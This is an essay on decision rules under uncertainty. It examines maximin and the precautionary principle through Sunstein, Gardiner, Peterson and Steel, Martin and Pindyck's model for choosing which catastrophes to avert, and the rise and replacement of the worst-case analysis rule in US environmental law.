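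Everyone knows roughly how rare plane crashes are, so the flight example shows that maximin is a bad rule for people who have likelihoods and ignore them. It doesn't show what someone with no likelihoods should do. Harsanyi would reject this distinction because he sides with the Bayesian school, which recommends expected utility under uncertainty too. The disagreement is about whether a rational person can ever be without a probability to use.

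### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

According to Sunstein, Rawls called maximin an "unusual rule" that makes sense in situations with three features. The chooser cannot assign probabilities or is extremely unsure of them, cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the other options might bring. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three features held to the highest degree. Harsanyi's job-seeker has a fair idea of the odds and cares a good deal about the job in Chicago, so Rawls could agree that flying is the right choice.

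The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He starts with a choice between option A, in which you either receive $100 or are shot, and option B, in which you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose B because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than being shot. Most people who don't know the likelihoods would presumably agree. Sunstein points out that likelihoods could reverse the choice. A might look better if it had a 99.99999 percent chance of bringing the $100 and B had the same chance of bringing the slap.

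Gardiner argues that people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He thought climate change qualified because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the harm could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. He made a similar case about genetically modified crops.

The condition about gains matters most. Maximin does harm when a planner pays $900 billion to remove a negligible risk, and this condition excludes such purchases because the planner would care about losing that much money. If the planner could remove the same danger for $1 billion, buying would be sensible at any likelihood above 0.1 percent, and even a planner unable to estimate the likelihood might find the decision easy. So Gardiner has a good defense of maximin where protection is cheap, but such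 cases are hard to find. Sunstein doubts that climate change is one, since following maximin would mean much higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty. Strict regulation of modified crops could take cheap nutrition away from very poor people. He adds that both the crops and nuclear power, to which the political theorist Jon Elster applied a similar argument in 1983, now look "badly out of date" as examples.

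Another reply, *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any one decision rule captures what people mean by precaution. It offers instead a handful of precautionary practices from navigation, which cannot be ranked by strength. If that is right, the failure of maximin in expensive cases does not count against other forms of precaution.

### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein has become less favorable to maximin. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) called the rule appealing whenever probabilities are missing, particularly for extremely bad outcomes. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but listed four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favors eliminating the worst outcome, either because it is fairly likely or because it is bad enough to outweigh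 a low probability. The third involves "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. These three all depend on knowing something about likelihood, so only the fourth, Knightian uncertainty, supports using maximin without that knowledge.

His 2024 essay takes up that case and considers four objections. He rejects two of them and concedes a good deal to the others.

One objection Sunstein takes seriously is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If people can escape an unquantifiable catastrophe for a dollar, they should pay the dollar, and they don't need a theory to see that. Disputed policies rarely involve such a small sacrifice. Eliminating the worst case in every pandemic might require people to stay at home "today, tomorrow and the day after". Sunstein concludes that anyone who wants to use maximin in real disputes has to abandon the condition that the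 chooser cares little for gains, and then has to explain why the rule still makes sense when it requires large sacrifices. He says the claim that it does is "not obviously right".

He rejects the objection, raised against Rawls by economists such as Kenneth Arrow and Richard Musgrave, that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. The objection rests on arithmetic. A planner who pays $900 billion to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000 billion must consider the loss at least 900,000 times as bad as its dollar value. At one in a billion, the multiple is 900 million. Under maximin, the planner should pay at every likelihood above zero, so no finite multiple is large enough to justify the rule. Musgrave thought that real people, even with a lot at stake, might well accept a lower guaranteed minimum in return for a chance of larger gains.

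Sunstein replies that the arithmetic requires a probability, which is unavailable under Knightian uncertainty. Someone who avoids a danger without any idea whether its chance is one in a billion or one in two is not showing infinite aversion to a small risk. But he accepts that the objection can work when the probability has known limits. If officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, strict maximin would still have them eliminate the risk, almost regardless of what they had to give up.

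He also rejects Friedman's claim that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. His reason, which he illustrated with his Labradors, is that a choice may reveal the probability someone acted on without giving that probability any basis.

He thinks the strongest objection is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, so the argument for maximin does not apply "outside of exotic cases". He grants this ("Fair enough") but replies that exotic cases do occur and that people are living with some now.

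This concession weakens the case for maximin more than he suggests. His reply about infinite risk aversion works only where nobody can set limits on the probability, and he has just agreed that such cases are rare. Musgrave's complaint still applies in the ordinary case, where we can give a range for the probability.

### What the axioms allow

Mathematicians have instead listed properties that a sensible rule for choosing under complete ignorance should have, then looked for rules that have them. Milnor (1951) began this work in *Games Against Nature*, and Maskin (1979) restates the main theorems in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*.

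Some properties are common ground. Relabeling the scenarios should not change the choice, nor should anyone choose an option that does worse than another in every scenario. Adding or dropping options should not upset the ranking of those that remain. Milnor showed that maximin is the only rule that meets these requirements together with three more. Splitting a scenario into identical copies must make no difference. If two options tie for best, an option that pays the average of the two in each scenario must be among the best too. And the rule must be continuous, so that an option that stays among the best while payoffs approach certain values is still among the best when they reach them. (Harsanyi's continuity complaint is a different one, about probabilities.)

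The main alternative to maximin, which goes back to Laplace, gives every scenario the same probability and maximizes expected utility. Milnor showed that it is the only rule that meets the common requirements and also keeps the choice the same when every option gets the same bonus in one scenario.

The planner's table shows that each rule does badly by the other's standard. If each of the three columns has a probability of one-third, the safeguard is best, with an average cost of $353 billion compared with $667 billion for doing nothing. But suppose the planner lists 98 different ways for a threat to get past the safeguard and gives each its own column. Removing the danger is now best under the equal-probability rule, though the planner has learned nothing. Maximin gives the same answer however the columns are split, which is an advantage for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities.

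On the other hand, suppose an ally promises the planner $200 billion if a threat arises, whichever option the planner has chosen. The worst case for doing nothing becomes a loss of $800 billion, while the worst case for removal is still the $900 billion spent when no threat arises. Maximin switches from removal to doing nothing. The promise doesn't change the difference in payoff between the options in any scenario, so it is hard to see why it should affect the choice.

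No rule avoids this sort of problem. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proved that five plausible requirements cannot all hold together. Maximin fails the one he calls strong dominance, which requires preferring an option that is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. For example, a free safeguard that stops some threats but leaves the worst case at $1,000 billion is no better than doing nothing under maximin. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, so it ranks the free safeguard above doing nothing. But if the safeguard cost one dollar, leximin would rank it below doing nothing, and leximin also violates the requirement about split scenarios.

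In 1972, Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz published a theorem showing that any rule meeting a short list of conditions, including the one about split scenarios, can depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each option. Doing nothing has a best outcome of zero and a worst of −$1,000 billion. Buying the safeguard has a best outcome of −$20 billion and a worst of −$1,020 billion, which are both lower. Every rule in the Arrow–Hurwicz family, including the most optimistic, therefore ranks the safeguard no higher than doing nothing. Partial protection looks worthless even without pessimism, because a planner who refuses to treat any scenario as more likely than another, or even to count scenarios, has no way to value a measure that works most of the time.

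Maximin also has trouble with a catastrophe that nothing can prevent. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, found that Milnor's axioms still lead to maximin when different scenarios allow different outcomes, provided the achievable payoffs overlap. If a planner's list of scenarios includes an asteroid strike that would destroy the city whatever anyone did, the payoffs may not overlap. Every option then has the same worst case apart from the money spent, so a planner who insisted on maximin would refuse to pay for protection against anything else.

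None of this proves that maximin is irrational. Sunstein, citing Arrow and Hurwicz and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's survey in *Games and Decisions* (1957), says the formal results are inconclusive and don't rule maximin out. In *Characterizing cautious choice*, Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) defend maximin on the grounds that people who use it are trying to avoid disaster rather than get the best result, which makes it a different activity from ordinary rational choice. They accept that when the number of scenarios is infinite, maximin can permit an option that does worse than another in every scenario, because the payoffs of both approach the same lower limit.

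### Comparing the worst case with what it costs to avoid it

Since neither the objections nor the axioms settle the matter, Sunstein asks when a prudent regulator should follow maximin. In a test he adapts from Elster, the regulator asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the regulator would lose by avoiding it. Answering these questions doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a rough sense of how much better or worse one outcome is than another, not just a ranking from best to worst.

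Suppose a new technology would, compared with a ban, bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires the ban. Sunstein would probably allow the technology, because a $10 million loss is minor and the possible gain is large. If those were the only two outcomes, the ban would have the higher expected value only if the loss were more than 99.5 percent likely. Where two options have similar downsides and one has a much better upside, he even suggests maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome.

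Sunstein's test improves on maximin, as the $1,000 billion disaster shows. A maximin planner would pay $1 billion, $300 billion or even $900 billion to remove the threat. Under Sunstein's test, the planner would readily pay $1 billion, because that improves the worst case by $999 billion. The planner would just as readily refuse to pay $900 billion, which improves the worst case by only $100 billion and is lost if no threat would have arisen. At $300 billion the test is inconclusive. Removal at that price is worth buying if the disaster is more than 30 percent likely, and a planner who can't say whether it is has to use judgment.

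Sunstein finds some support for a middle course in research by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on how people want to distribute goods. Most people preferred to raise the average as far as possible while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum, rather than maximize the average alone or follow Rawls in focusing on the worst-off. Although a government can guarantee a minimum income, it cannot guarantee a minimum outcome against a disaster that it can make less likely but not impossible. Partial safeguards matter most against such disasters.

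For the hardest cases, Sunstein says that no simple rule is defensible and that decision theory cannot supply the judgment needed. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He says these measures would help people sleep at night, and he accepts that we may "end up taking too many precautions."

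This is a sensible enough attitude to error. Someone who can't tell too much protection from too little may prefer too much, especially if the excess costs little. But it gives no rule for when to stop. Saying that people have taken too many precautions assumes there is a right amount, and Sunstein offers no way to find it. Excess can also do harm, as in his own example of a society that faces many possible catastrophes and may spend everything on one of them. A planner who has already spent $100 billion and wants to know whether to spend another $10 billion would learn from Sunstein only that spending too much is forgivable.

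## Why severity cannot say which catastrophe comes first

A planner who faces several catastrophes has to decide how much to spend in total and how to divide the money between them. Severity ranks outcomes from bad to worst, so it seems better suited to dividing the money than to setting the total, but it often fails to separate the worst hazards, which are the ones severity-only reasoning is meant to deal with.

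### Ties between catastrophes

Sunstein notes that some people seem to think AI creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, and that others think the same about climate change. Suppose an engineered virus, an asteroid and a hostile AI could each kill everyone on Earth. A planner who considers only severity has no reason to start with one rather than another. Counting future generations would not help, because it makes every extinction worse by the same amount.

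The planner could divide the money equally among the hazards, but disease would then get three shares instead of one if the list counted natural viruses, laboratory leaks and deliberate attacks separately. Equal shares can also be wasteful. A city of a million people might face two hazards that would each kill everyone, one with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000. If $50 million would halve either risk, spending it on the likelier hazard would save an expected 500 lives a year, while spending it on the other would save an expected 0.5.

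When hazards are equally severe, severity cannot determine which to address first. Under the marginal stopping rule, the next dollar reduces expected loss by −p′(x)L. Since L is the same for every hazard, the dollar should go where it reduces probability the most, which is not always the most likely hazard. If $1 billion would lower one risk from 10 to 9.9 percent and another from 1 to 0.5 percent, the planner should spend it on the second, where it removes five times as much probability.

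A small difference in severity can mislead a planner more than a tie would. If a nuclear war would leave 10,000 survivors and an asteroid would leave none, a planner who ranks by severity alone puts the asteroid first, even if the war is a thousand times more likely.

Some people would call extinction infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any likelihood above zero is still infinite, so comparing extinction risks by expected loss also produces a tie. The planner can still choose the precaution that most reduces the overall chance of extinction, but that means ranking the precautions by likelihood alone.

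### When one catastrophe takes the whole budget

Sunstein describes a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. If it pays to eliminate even one, it may have nothing left to spend on lesser hazards that are 90 percent likely. Maximin seems to require heavy spending on every catastrophic hazard, which Sunstein thinks could leave the society in "real poverty and distress".

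He gives no prices, so suppose the society has $100 billion, enough to eliminate either one catastrophic hazard or ten lesser ones. The catastrophe would cost $10,000 billion. Each lesser hazard would cost $200 billion and is 90 percent likely, so eliminating all ten saves an expected $1,800 billion. Eliminating the catastrophic hazard is better only if it is more than 18 percent likely. The society doesn't know whether it is, and can't find out from the size of the catastrophe.

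If the society could afford to eliminate only one of ten equally catastrophic hazards, it would spend nothing under strict maximin, as it would whenever the worst case cannot be ruled out. Sunstein's society goes wrong because it treats each hazard as if it were the only one.

A defender could answer that survival comes first, because a society can recover from poverty but not from extinction. This is a good reason to give extinction a lot of weight, but eliminating one of ten extinction hazards doesn't secure survival. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of happening, eliminating one raises the chance of survival from about 35 to 39 percent, which may well be worth hardship. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the same hardship raises the chance of survival by about 0.0001 percentage points.

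### When the precaution has a worst case too

More money would solve the crowding-out problem, but not the problem that a precaution might itself do great harm. Sunstein (2002) raised this second problem in *The Paralyzing Principle* for the strong precautionary principle, which he took to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that the principle gives no guidance because "it forbids all courses of action, including inaction."

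Some precautions do harm by withholding something useful. Requiring long trials of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but delays drugs that would save lives. Other precautions replace one hazard with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. If a strict limit on arsenic makes tap water expensive, people may switch to private wells that contain more arsenic. Costly rules may also harm health by making people poorer.

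By Sunstein's figures, keeping the US arsenic limit at 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year in the worst case. Lowering it to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million, and Sunstein doesn't endorse any of them. At those rates, spending $200 million would lead to between 4 and about 30 deaths. Depending on which figures are right, the stricter limit could prevent almost 100 deaths a year on balance or cause more than 20.

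Someone who judged the two policies only by these worst cases, more than 100 deaths against about 30, would choose the stricter limit. The strong precautionary principle doesn't include that comparison, since it rules out any policy that might cause harm. Comparing worst cases avoids the paralysis here, but not when both policies might end in the same catastrophe.

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson examined a "catastrophe principle", under which people should stop an activity if it might lead to catastrophe, however improbable that is. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A standard objection to the wager is that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. Similarly, greenhouse gas emissions might lead to catastrophe, but so might a ban on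 them, for example by causing an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war. The catastrophe principle therefore rules out both the emissions and the ban.

The catastrophe principle leaves out likelihood, so it gives no grounds for dismissing the path from a ban to a nuclear war as far-fetched. Most people would dismiss it, perhaps rightly, but they would be judging how likely it is. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic brings in the same kind of judgment.

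Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance because people usually consider only one of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, tend to think of nature as benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put some of them in more danger. He accepts that the principle can do good where officials neglect distant environmental harms. But either choice may carry environmental risks, as with nuclear power, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them.

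### Peterson's incoherence result

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that a precautionary rule also can't avoid paralysis by using likelihood to compare catastrophes while refusing to trade them against ordinary benefits. He assumed that people can say which outcomes are more likely but can't put numbers on them, and he divided outcomes into fatal and nonfatal.

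*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out the weakest version of the precautionary principle that Peterson considered. Under this version, people should prefer the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson thought no supporter of precaution could reasonably reject it.

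He then added a condition about trade-offs. If an act becomes less likely to bring a very good outcome and more likely to bring a merely good one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for the loss. Boyer-Kassem illustrates this with numbers adapted from a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel. Here they are as two separate gambles, with the −10 outcome counted as fatal:

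| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Gamble 2 | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both gambles have an average value of zero. If the lower chance of −10 in gamble 2 exactly makes up for the lower chance of +10, the two gambles are equally good. But under the precautionary principle, gamble 2 is better because a fatal outcome is less likely. Peterson proved that the principle and the trade-off condition contradict each other under two standard requirements: preferences form a complete ranking, and nobody prefers an act whose outcome is no better in any possible state of the world.

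Peterson concluded that the precautionary principle was at fault. Boyer-Kassem instead blames the trade-off condition, since supporters of precaution may deny that ordinary gains can ever make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. He also objects that the proof requires a full list of possible outcomes, while people often invoke precaution when they don't have one. For example, nobody had such a list before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer.

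Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, showed that the conflict holds under much weaker assumptions. It requires only one case in which someone may acceptably choose an option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, even if people can't compare every likelihood or rank every option.

Such cases are easy to find if death counts as catastrophic for the person choosing. Suppose one operation kills 1 percent of patients and fully cures 20 percent, while another kills 2 percent and fully cures 80 percent. The remaining patients recover partly in both cases. Many people would choose the second, and few would call them irrational. A defender of precaution could say that catastrophes for whole societies are different, but would then have to reject every such trade where a society is at stake.

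Softening the principle causes other problems. Without provisos that make some catastrophic risk acceptable, even a minute increase in that risk could outweigh any benefit. But *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that each kind of proviso it considers violates a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet. Ignoring small increases would be dangerous because a government that ignored every increase of 0.1 percentage points could accept a hundred of them and end up with 10 points of extra risk.

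Peterson's principle uses likelihood, so his result doesn't apply directly to severity-only reasoning. The result shows that likelihood is not enough if people use it only to avoid catastrophe and never to weigh catastrophe against anything else. A planner who reasoned that way would have Sunstein's crowding-out problem, spending the whole budget to lower a catastrophic risk from 2 to 1 percent before spending anything on a nearly certain disaster just below the threshold for catastrophe.

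### Steel's consistency and proportion

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel defends the principle against the charge that it leads to paralysis, but he thinks several common defenses fail. One requires a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. Steel answers that the harm from a precaution may meet the same requirement, and then the principle still recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

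Another defense is to consider only the danger at hand. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs may encourage resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm. He also rejects appeals to the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A government acts when it regulates, so the stricter duty not to do harm would cover any harm its regulations cause.

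Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks: how much evidence is needed, how bad the harm must be and what precaution to take. One version bans an activity if it might possibly cause irreversible harm. Another requires replacing the activity, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that it will cause such harm. Steel adds two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Together they make up what he calls proportionality, which roughly means that the precaution should match the "plausibility and severity of the threat."

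This answers Manson. The version that bans anything with a possible catastrophic outcome also rules out its own ban on greenhouse gases, and so fails the consistency test. A version that requires some scientific evidence may pass, because there is evidence that the gases do serious harm and little evidence that limiting them would cause a nuclear war. Steel applies the same test to war, arguing that the principle can't justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq if no version can consistently recommend it.

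But the test works by raising the standard of evidence until the harm from the precaution no longer meets it and the original threat still does. This reintroduces likelihood as a rough judgment rather than a number.

Steel could reply that plausibility means something other than likelihood, such as whether scientists understand how the harm would come about. The two do differ. Scientists understand very well how a large asteroid could devastate the Earth, and they also know that such impacts are extremely rare. But if plausibility leaves out that rarity, asteroids would rank near the top of a list of threats. To rank them lower, a planner needs to consider likelihood too. Efficiency doesn't settle the order either, since it only helps people choose the cheapest precaution against a given threat.

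### Two catastrophes with known likelihoods

Ranking catastrophes sensibly requires knowing their likelihoods, but it isn't simple even then. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) starts with two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a later date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so together they would cut it to a quarter. Society can avert either one by giving up 35 percent of its consumption, both now and at the later date.

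They measure welfare by a formula in which losing a dollar hurts more when people have less:

welfare = −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later)

The result is always negative, and a number closer to zero is better. With consumption today set at 1, the choices look like this:

| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
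| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting one catastrophe is worth up to 40 percent of consumption. At that price, society would consume 0.6 now and 0.3 later, for a welfare of −5, the same as if it had done nothing. The actual price is 35 percent, so each catastrophe passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet society does best by averting only one, and it can choose either because they are identical.

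This is because the two decisions affect each other. While both catastrophes threaten, people expect to be very poor later, so preventing one of the losses is especially valuable. Once society has averted one, people will be less poor later, and averting the other is worth only a third of their remaining consumption, just below the 35 percent it costs. A society that faced only one of these catastrophes from the start should also refuse to pay, for the same reason.

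### Why starting with the worst can go wrong

Martin and Pindyck call it plausible but wrong to deal with the worst catastrophe first and then consider the rest. Their example has one large catastrophe and two smaller ones. Averting the large one is worth half of consumption and costs a third of consumption. Averting either smaller one is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth.

In their full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can happen repeatedly. With the same attitude to losses as before, society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

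(1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ (product of 1 + cost for each catastrophe)

If averting a catastrophe is worth a fraction w of consumption and costs a fraction τ, its benefit in this formula is 1/(1 − w) − 1 and its cost is 1/(1 − τ) − 1. Martin and Pindyck summarize the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Averting the large catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and averting each smaller one has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

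| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

A planner who can avert only one of the three catastrophes should choose the large one. Averting one of the smaller ones as well raises the score to 1.39, but averting the third lowers it, so the planner stops at two. Starting with the large catastrophe makes the planner miss the best choice, which is to avert only the two smaller ones. Averting both costs 36 percent of consumption, only slightly more than averting the large one, and brings a fifth more benefit.

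The benefits in this example already take likelihood into account, so even a planner with a correct list of benefits and costs can choose the wrong set. With seven catastrophes there are 128 possible sets, and in general the planner has to compare them all.

Smaller hazards can add up to the same problem. Suppose averting each of many identical catastrophes is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Society should avert only 17 of them, even if there are hundreds. If people are more averse to risk, so that losing a dollar hurts a poor person even more, the number falls to 9 or 6. So even if each of the 1,000 hazards facing Sunstein's society were worth eliminating on its own, it might be wrong to eliminate them all.

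Martin and Pindyck prove that if the benefit and cost of averting each catastrophe stay the same, a sufficiently risk-averse society should avert exactly one. More caution can therefore mean less protection, because protection makes people poorer and a very cautious society minds that more.

These results matter for programs that take up a noticeable share of the economy. A city planner deciding whether to strengthen a dam can usually rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as long as there aren't too many such projects. The results also depend on Martin and Pindyck's choice to express the cost of averting a catastrophe as a permanent tax on consumption. They acknowledge that if protection and catastrophes both changed the growth rate instead, planners could again judge each catastrophe separately. Allowing partial protection changes the results little.

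### Seven real catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck then apply the model to seven real threats. In this table, the average loss is the drop in consumption each time the event happens, and for pandemics and nuclear terrorism it includes an allowance for deaths. The last two columns show how much of its consumption society would give up to avert each threat, and whether it should do so:

| Catastrophe | Expected events per year | Average loss | Cost of averting | Lower risk aversion | Higher risk aversion |
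|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic virus | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, leave | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, leave |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, leave |
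| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, leave | 2.0%, leave |

Each of the seven is worth averting when considered alone, but averting all of them is not optimal in the model at either level of risk aversion. A planner who ranked them by average loss would start with the climate catastrophe. At the lower level of risk aversion, however, the climate catastrophe is one of the two that society should not avert, because it is so much rarer than the others. A pandemic is slightly less severe but five times as likely, and averting it costs half as much.

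With higher risk aversion, the climate catastrophe joins the list, and bioterrorism and storms drop off. This partly supports worst-case reasoning, since people who particularly dislike large losses have good reason to give severe outcomes extra weight. But calculating how much extra weight is enough in the model still requires the likelihoods.

Martin and Pindyck stress that their numbers are rough. For floods, storms and earthquakes, they could draw on a study of 2,597 disasters in 196 countries, but their 2 percent cost of averting a pandemic is a guess. They leave out nuclear war and asteroids because they consider them much less likely.

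Their figure for nuclear terrorism is an average of two very different estimates. The political scientist Graham Allison put the chance of an attack on the United States at about 50 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 attacks a year, while others put it at around 5 percent, or about 0.005 attacks a year. At the lower rate, with lower risk aversion and everything else unchanged, averting nuclear terrorism would be worth only about 1.1 percent of consumption instead of 8.6. That is less than the 3 percent it costs, so society should not pay to avert it, although each attack would do just as much harm.

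## How likelihood returns through the choice of credible scenarios

Martin and Pindyck left nuclear war and asteroids off their list because they thought both much less likely than the threats they kept. A planner who reasons from severity alone must also leave some scenarios out, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding one more failure. But that planner cannot give low likelihood as the reason.

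Take the city's dam, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year and would kill 10,000 people. Suppose a festival fills the valley below it for one week in fifty, and that the warning sirens and the only bridge out each fail independently 1 time in 100. Each row of this table adds a failure or a piece of bad luck to the row above:

| Scenario | Deaths | Chance in a given year | Expected deaths a year |
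|---|---|---|---|
| The dam fails | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| It fails during the festival | 25,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.05 |
| The sirens fail too | 40,000 | 1 in 50 million | 0.0008 |
| The bridge is out as well | 50,000 | 1 in 5 billion | 0.00001 |

A planner who looks only at the deaths would prepare for the last row, until a colleague thought of a fifth.

### What "realistic" leaves out

Rules for worst-case planning usually use an adjective to limit which scenarios count. Nuclear regulators used to speak of the "maximum credible accident", bank supervisors ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", and Gardiner applies his precautionary principle only to "realistic" threats. These words come without numbers, but a planner who calls the fourth dam scenario unrealistic must be thinking of how rarely so many things would go wrong together, since each of them is possible.

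Sunstein writes in a footnote about Gardiner that if we can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, "then we are able to assign some probabilities, at least." He supposes Gardiner has in mind cases where we know that the likelihood of a bad outcome is trivial. That is reasonable, but awkward for a rule meant for people who cannot assign probabilities. Someone who sorts threats this way has placed some below a certain level of likelihood and the rest above it, so their uncertainty is bounded rather than Knightian.

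A defender could answer that a threat is "realistic" if there is good evidence that it could happen at all, however unlikely it is. The US government spent several years trying to write a rule along these lines.

### The worst-case rule in US environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the law, issued binding regulations for these statements. One of them, 40 CFR 1502.22, required an agency to disclose what information was missing, and to obtain it if it was essential and the cost was not exorbitant. If the agency couldn't obtain the information, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If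 it then went ahead, it had to add a "worst case analysis" and say how probable that case was.

So the original rule included likelihood. According to the Council on Environmental Quality (1985), the rule's apparent purpose was to stop agencies from ignoring uncertain harms, although the Council found nothing in its own records to explain why it had chosen a worst case to do this. The purpose was good, because an agency that counts every harm it can't estimate as zero is also making an assumption about likelihood, which is usually a bad one.

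The Fifth Circuit was the first appeals court to interpret the rule, in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a dispute over a plan to build an oil terminal for supertankers inside Galveston Bay. Almost all of Texas's commercial fishing depended on the bay as a nursery for fish. Tankers averaging 50,000 tons already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay, and the terminal would admit ships of up to 320,000 tons. The Army Corps of Engineers estimated the probability of a spill and modeled how oil from an average spill would spread over 24 hours. From this it concluded that any spill would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole.

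The Sierra Club wanted a study of a supertanker losing its entire cargo. The trial court admitted that the Corps's "quite limited" model could not support a conclusion about any spill, but thought a worst-case study would add nothing. The appeals court disagreed, found the impact statement inadequate, and reversed the decision to grant the permits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983).

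Worst-case analysis suited this dispute well. A ship cannot spill more oil than it carries, so the scenario had a natural limit, although a collision between two supertankers could spill more. A model of the average spill could not show what would happen at that limit.

The following year, *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* had no such limit. The Ninth Circuit ordered the Bureau of Land Management to prepare a worst-case analysis that assumed certain herbicides used on federal forest land cause cancer in people. The Bureau objected that this would be guesswork, because no credible data supported the idea that the herbicides could cause cancer at any dose. The doubt was about whether the harm existed, rather than about the size of a known kind of accident.

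### How the Council replaced it

In its 1983 draft guidance, the Council first suggested that agencies should have to follow the rule only once the probability of harm passed a threshold. Critics objected that this would weaken the study of unlikely catastrophes, and the Council withdrew the draft. In December 1984 it asked the public whether a threshold should depend on severe consequences, probability or scientific credibility.

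It received 161 responses, and most reported problems with the worst-case requirement. Many pointed out that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, wrote that the rule had no visible connection to the disciplines that study uncertainty, so it was not surprising "that no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

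The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) chose scientific credibility as the test in its final rule. An agency that lacked information now had to summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm by generally accepted methods. It still had to consider low-probability catastrophes if the analysis had the support of credible scientific evidence, did not rest on "pure conjecture" and was "within the rule of reason". The rule no longer required a worst-case analysis or an indication of how probable the worst case was, though the Council encouraged agencies to give probabilities where they had reliable ones.

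The new test partly separated evidence from likelihood. A remote catastrophe counted if there was good evidence that it could happen, and agencies had to report responsible minority opinions as well as the majority view. The test would exclude the herbicide scenario if the Bureau was right about the data, but it would keep all the dam scenarios, because nobody doubts that sirens fail and bridges close.

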